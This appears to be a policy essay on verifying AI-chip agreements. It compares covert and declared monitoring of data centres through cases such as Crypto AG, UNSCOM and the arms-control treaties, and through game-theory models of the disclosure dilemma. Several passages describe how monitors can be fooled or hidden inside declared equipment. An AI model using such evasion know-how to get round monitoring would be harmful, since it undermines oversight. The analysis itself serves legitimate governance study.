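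Engineers have also built many of the components that the MIRI design needs. Stock exchanges tap and record their networks, as Deutsche Börse did in Frankfurt with 60 commercial devices. The US government once expected federal civilian agencies at the highest level of its security logging standard to keep complete copies of network traffic for 72 hours. In May 2026 it replaced that standard with a risk-based one. Researchers at Rice University built a high-speed device that removes hidden signals from network traffic, and the engineering firm Amodo Design is testing taps for AI data centres. Cankaya has shown that a computer can exactly reproduce the work of a small AI model, as computers in the sealed rooms would need to do.

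The combination is the untested part. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper with contributors from Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab, proposes a tap in which processors that are not mutually trusted check one another's hashes. The design is schematic, and engineers still have to build and attack it. Cankaya lists basic open questions, including how to install the taps securely, how to power them and how an alarm could reach the Verifier safely. He calls his design his best current idea and asks specialists to point out its flaws. He aims, ambitiously, for installation to take weeks or months and cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware.

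Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They recommend voluntary pilots by companies, and teams paid to attack the prototypes. Koopmanschap and Barten assessed technical feasibility but not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that could delay even a device that worked perfectly. In his review of verification methods, Ansari lists physical inspection as deployable now. An agreement signed soon would therefore probably begin with inspectors, along with the interviews and whistleblower programmes that, according to the RAND paper, are the quickest to set up.

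## What the cases show about secrecy, evidence and trust

The nine cases range from cipher machines that intelligence services rigged for decades to monitors that nobody has built yet.

| Case | What was hidden | From whom | Did it detect anything? | Could the findings be used openly? | What followed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Weakened ciphers and the company's real owners | Customer governments | Yes, on a large scale | No | Most customers stayed for years; Swiss inquiry in 2020 |
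| NSA interdiction | Alterations to computers and routers | Recipients and, by their account, manufacturers | Yes, including access to Syrian telephone networks | No | Protests from Cisco; modest sales losses with several causes |
| US–Soviet nuclear treaties | What satellites and listening posts could detect | The other superpower | Yes, including suspected violations | Only in part; inspectors' findings could | Washington admitted satellite photography in 1978 and no treaty ended |
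| Test-ban and silo sensors | A possible second message inside the agreed one | The host government | Never deployed | Yes, by design | Simmons reported the flaw before deployment |
| Iraq and Iran | Antennas reportedly hidden in UN equipment in Iraq; in Iran, an unproven charge | Iraq and the UN inspectors | Reportedly, Iraqi military communications | No | UNSCOM lost support; Iran kept cameras out of Karaj for six months |
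| Trackers in server shipments | Location devices in packaging and reportedly some servers | Suspected smugglers and sometimes shippers | No public figures | Yes, in court, but no known AI chip case has done so | Criticism from Chinese state media |
| Nvidia's H20 | An alleged backdoor | Chinese buyers, according to China's regulator | Nothing known | No evidence published | Officials discouraged purchases |
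| Chip Security Act | Nothing about the check's existence | Nobody | Not yet law | Yes, by the US government | Does not apply |
| Jointly inspected monitors | Test questions and each state's data | The other state | Untested | Yes, by design | Does not apply |

Hidden devices were most useful when their owners did not need to convince anyone else. No government in these cases persuaded a rival or a sceptical third country with readings from a device it kept secret.

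The table can include only operations that were exposed or alleged. It omits working devices that are still hidden, so it probably overstates how often such secrets come out. It is better evidence about what happens after exposure, which varies a good deal. Crypto AG's customers mostly kept buying, while UNSCOM never returned to Iraq.

### Why a state may be unable to use what it knows

Political scientists have studied the disclosure dilemma well beyond arms control. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson explain that a state that reveals a violation may rally other countries against the violator, which they call an incrimination benefit. But the violator and others may change their behaviour, for example by switching to another telephone line or arresting an informant, and the harm this does to the revealing state is an adaptation cost. The state faces a dilemma only if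 both are significant. Revealing a satellite photograph does the state little harm, for instance, if the target already knows about the satellite or can't afford to move its factory underground.

In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to stop Pakistan, but they kept quiet. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's government published its intelligence on the Soviet missiles, which won support at home and abroad. In a March 1963 memorandum, the CIA complained that the Soviets now knew "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future."

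A state could publish its conclusion and leave out the sensitive details, which intelligence officials call scrubbing. Carnegie and Carson think this usually fails because other governments can't check a bare conclusion or follow it up. Those governments also suspect manipulation, since the accuser nearly always has a stake in the outcome. Showing the full evidence only to close allies leaves out other governments whose support the state may need. In Carnegie and Carson's example, Washington might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board.

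The cases suggest that governments can share secret evidence with an international body without making it public. A government gives its evidence to a few vetted officials, who store it securely, compare it with other sources and publish only their findings. For this to work, governments must trust the officials to keep secrets and judge evidence impartially. A body with its own inspectors can also treat the intelligence as a tip, send a team to the site and publish what the team finds, so nobody has to reveal the original source.

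Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that governments gave the IAEA more intelligence after it improved its protection of secrets. Better protection may not explain all of the increase. They say the end of the Cold War made the reforms politically possible, and it could also have made governments more willing to share. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) dates the agency's growing use of outside information to the years after the 1991 Gulf War, when the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme gave governments another reason to help.

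Confidential information held by international bodies also leaks. After a graph reached the Associated Press, the Carnegie Endowment warned that careless handling of such material would seriously damage the agency's credibility. An official at one international body told the researchers Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states known for hacking to get into some of its systems. Carnegie and Carson still think such protection is worthwhile because it keeps out most governments and everyone else.

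Governments also choose which intelligence to share, and they have reason to expose rivals and shield friends. An inspectorate for AI chips that relied on American tips might hear a lot about China and little about American allies, without knowing what was missing. Besides protecting sources, governments can have another motive for keeping violations secret. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken a rule, because it shows how often states break it and makes the cheating look more threatening to everyone else.

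The vault would suit a satellite photograph or an informant's report better than readings from a secretly altered chip. To explain where the readings came from, the government would have to admit to the international body that it had tampered with a member's equipment. The body's officials would then have to either report the tampering to that member or hide it. If they hid it and the member found out, they would lose the reputation for neutrality that made their findings valuable.

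### When states reveal a secret capability

A government with a secret advantage also has to decide whether to tell its rival. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes military capabilities that stop working once the enemy understands them. A new tank is still useful after the enemy has heard of it, but a way of disabling missiles through a flaw in their systems may work only until the enemy fixes the flaw. The title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the country is attacked. The Soviets haven't yet told anyone about the machine, so it can't deter an attack.

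A rival may not believe a government that simply announces a secret capability, but demonstrating the capability shows the rival what to fix. In International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long explained how governments might choose between secrecy and disclosure. They should consider whether they have other ways of doing the same thing and how easily the rival could respond. A capability should stay secret if it is irreplaceable and easy to counter, but governments can reveal it for political effect if it is replaceable and hard to counter.

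His main example is the American ability to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s, tracking gave Washington a warning of war that it could hardly get elsewhere, and the Soviets seemed able to fix the weakness that made it possible, so the Americans kept it secret. A spy ring led by John Walker revealed it to the Soviets, who then built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines near home, where they could protect them. By the 1980s the Americans had regained some of the ability and believed the Soviets would struggle to build really quiet submarines. American admirals therefore discussed tracking fairly openly in Congress, to persuade Moscow that it could not keep up.

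The same reasoning supports one of President Reagan's decisions better than another. In 1983 his administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. Green and Long note that such intercepts were useful but hardly unique, and that the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist a costly change of procedures. By the same standards, he should have kept quiet about Libya's messages in 1986, because they came from Crypto AG's machines, which were a much more valuable source and which customers could have stopped using.

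These examples are mostly American and come from one rivalry, and Long says his two factors are only a starting point. Still, the factors help explain why publicity did so little harm to the trackers in server shipments. Investigators have other ways of following chips, and the news gave smugglers no easy countermeasure. A secretly altered AI chip, by contrast, might be a government's only way to see what a rival was computing, and a rival that learned of it could move sensitive work to other chips. The government would therefore have strong reason to keep the alteration secret.

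A state can sometimes reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works, as Holmes (2020) noted in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's research. The superpowers did something similar with their satellites. Holmes also warned that forces perform badly with equipment too secret to practise with. The owner of a hidden monitor would have a similar problem, because it could not openly test how often the device raised false alarms in the rival's data centre.

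### When proof of compliance helps an attacker

Inspection can endanger an honest state, because inspectors who can see whether it is complying may also learn how to attack it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use this danger to explain why rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when both would save money. Fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state could let in enough inspectors to remove the doubt.

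In their model, one state is tempted to arm and the other monitors it. An attempt to arm in secret costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ in each period, after which everyone knows about it. If the attempt fails, the monitor detects it with probability τ. *S* is the total value that the agreement creates for the two states, and *G* is what the cheat would gain by succeeding. Ignoring a small discount for delay, an agreement can hold if

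(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left-hand side is the largest reward a cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

Suppose that *S* is 10, *G* is 60, *k* is 1 and λ is 10%. The temptation is then 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5, and the left-hand side is 1 + 9τ, so the monitor has to detect at least 44% of failed attempts. If λ rises to 15%, the monitor has to detect at least 76%. Better algorithms could raise the required detection rate for an AI agreement in this way, because they would let a violator finish sooner.

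That gives the minimum amount of monitoring. There is also a maximum, because the monitoring state learns more about the other's defences as access increases. Beyond some point it would gain more by using that knowledge in a war or an arms race than by keeping the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring gave the monitoring state no military advantage, some level of monitoring would always be enough, however strong the temptation to cheat.

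They test the theory on three periods. Iraq's obstruction of the inspectors is their clearest example of the danger. In recordings captured from Saddam Hussein's government, he and his officials discussed whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. Senior American officials mostly took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspections, because spies and reporters could see the large ships during the years they took to build. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces, whose equipment and factories looked much like civilian ones. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how weak it was. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which could have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend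 it.

In the early 1980s the United States demanded the right to inspect Soviet missile facilities at any time and in any place. It eventually decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The INF Treaty became possible after negotiators settled for narrower access, including the gate checks at Votkinsk and Magna.

The arms races in these three periods account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The evidence that the trade-off was decisive is weaker. Coe and Vaynman judge its severity partly from what officials said, and officials who disliked an agreement for other reasons had a motive to call it a security risk. The INF Treaty also came after Soviet political leaders changed how they regarded their own military's objections.

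Governments want to limit dangerous uses of AI chips without losing valuable civilian ones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this dilemma as common to almost all technology. Inspectors need closer access when forbidden and permitted work look alike, but civilian companies own many of the relevant data centres, which hold fewer military secrets than a missile base. Harack and colleagues nevertheless assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and design their checks for that harder case.

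### The case for hiding a monitor

A government can't plan its cheating around a monitoring device it doesn't know about. A hidden device also needs no permission, so it may stay in place after a government expels inspectors. It could still work after an agreement collapsed, when declared equipment might be gone and the need for information would be greatest. Coe and Vaynman give this argument some theoretical support, since in their model an agreement can rest entirely on spying if the spying is good enough.

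But their model assumes that both states know how good the monitoring is. Suppose the monitor in the example above must detect 44% of cheating attempts to deter the other state. A hidden device has raised the detection rate to 60%, but the other state believes it is 20%. That state will cheat and probably get caught, though it would have complied if it had known the true rate. Catching the cheat is a success for a customs agent, but for governments that wanted to prevent a dangerous training run, the agreement has already failed.

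A government could deter cheats by hinting that some chips contained hidden monitors, but honest buyers would also hear the rumour and could not tell whether it concerned their own chips. The government could instead demonstrate the monitoring and mislead the rival about how it worked, as the United States reportedly did with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. That would not help much either, because an accusation about a particular computation would reveal to its owner which machines to search.

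Each use of the evidence also risks losing the source. If every accusation had an independent 20% chance of revealing the method, the chance of exposure after five accusations would be about 67%. The owner would therefore make accusations only about the most serious violations, and smaller ones would go unpunished even when detected.

Discovery of covert monitoring could do the most harm where cooperation was already working. Inspectors and neutral bodies depend on the monitored state believing that they will reveal only what it agreed to reveal. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could ease the conflict between transparency and security, but they cite the reported American infiltration of UNSCOM as an example of what would make a state refuse. If a government expects hidden devices to come with agreed ones, it will weigh the risks of both before it opens a data centre. It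 can then safely accept less monitoring, even if nobody has hidden anything.

Crypto AG's long survival shows that discovery doesn't always have this effect. But its customers depended on foreign equipment, and many feared their neighbours more than they feared the United States. A major power that found a hidden monitor could leave the agreement, and might be glad of a reason to do so.

The argument about insurance is the hardest to dismiss. A government that needs to convince only itself can act on secret evidence, for example by strengthening its own defences. But covert monitoring provides this insurance only if a rival buys the monitored hardware and keeps using it. The Soviet Union and China avoided Crypto AG's machines, and China is now building its own chip industry. A state preparing to break an agreement would have even more reason to do the prohibited work on chips it had made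 itself.

### The case for declaring one

Smugglers and treaty violators can study a declared monitor and try to fool it, as prosecutors say happened in the Super Micro case. A treaty monitor can still succeed without catching every attempt if it makes cheating unattractive. Repeated checks can deter a large, slow violation, but they are much less effective against one that needs a few dozen chips for a week.

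False alarms are easier to handle when monitoring is declared. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves them out, but they note that more frequent false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state may be punished even if it complies. When a declared meter gives a strange reading, both sides can examine the meter for a fault. If a hidden meter malfunctions, the accused state has no way to show that the reading is wrong, and the other side can't tell its denial from a guilty state's.

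Declaring a device doesn't reveal everything inside it. A declared monitor could be a good place to hide another one, because the host has already agreed to let it in, supply it with power and let it transmit. Antennas were reportedly hidden this way in UNSCOM's equipment. Joint inspection is the remedy, but it does not yet work for advanced AI chips, so the owner of a chip declared as a monitor would learn little from the declaration about what else the chip could do.

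The monitored state can also refuse inspections, as Iraq and Iran did. Other governments can see a refusal and respond to it without revealing an intelligence source, but they may misinterpret it. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq refused out of fear for the regime, and its refusals left other countries without the reassurance that might have prevented the 2003 invasion. A government that locks inspectors out of a data centre might be hiding a forbidden model or an ordinary military secret, and other governments could not tell which from the refusal alone.

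### Spying alongside an agreement

Declared monitoring and intelligence gathering can support each other. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, observes that inspectors have the legitimacy to enter a site and settle an allegation, while intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of a secret site. Arms control agreements generally permit the agencies to share what they find. This sharing is controversial, but Acton thought it had become more common, especially in the IAEA's investigation of Iran.

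An agreement on AI chips could work in much the same way. A satellite image or an informant might point to an undeclared building, and inspectors could then ask to enter it. The intelligence would only have to justify the visit. The inspectors' findings could persuade third countries because the inspectors could explain how they got them.

The ABM Treaty shows that rivals can acknowledge satellite spying, and even protect it, without revealing their methods. If a government learned that an American satellite was better than it had thought, it might move equipment or put a roof over it, but it could still trust its own computers.

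Altering a rival's hardware destroys that trust. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a planted device can increase the monitoring state's advantage in a conflict, for instance by letting it switch off equipment in a crisis, without reassuring the other side.

States could promise not to alter each other's chips, as the superpowers promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. A promise about chips would be much harder to check, because a government usually notices when someone jams or damages its satellite but may own an altered chip for years without knowing.
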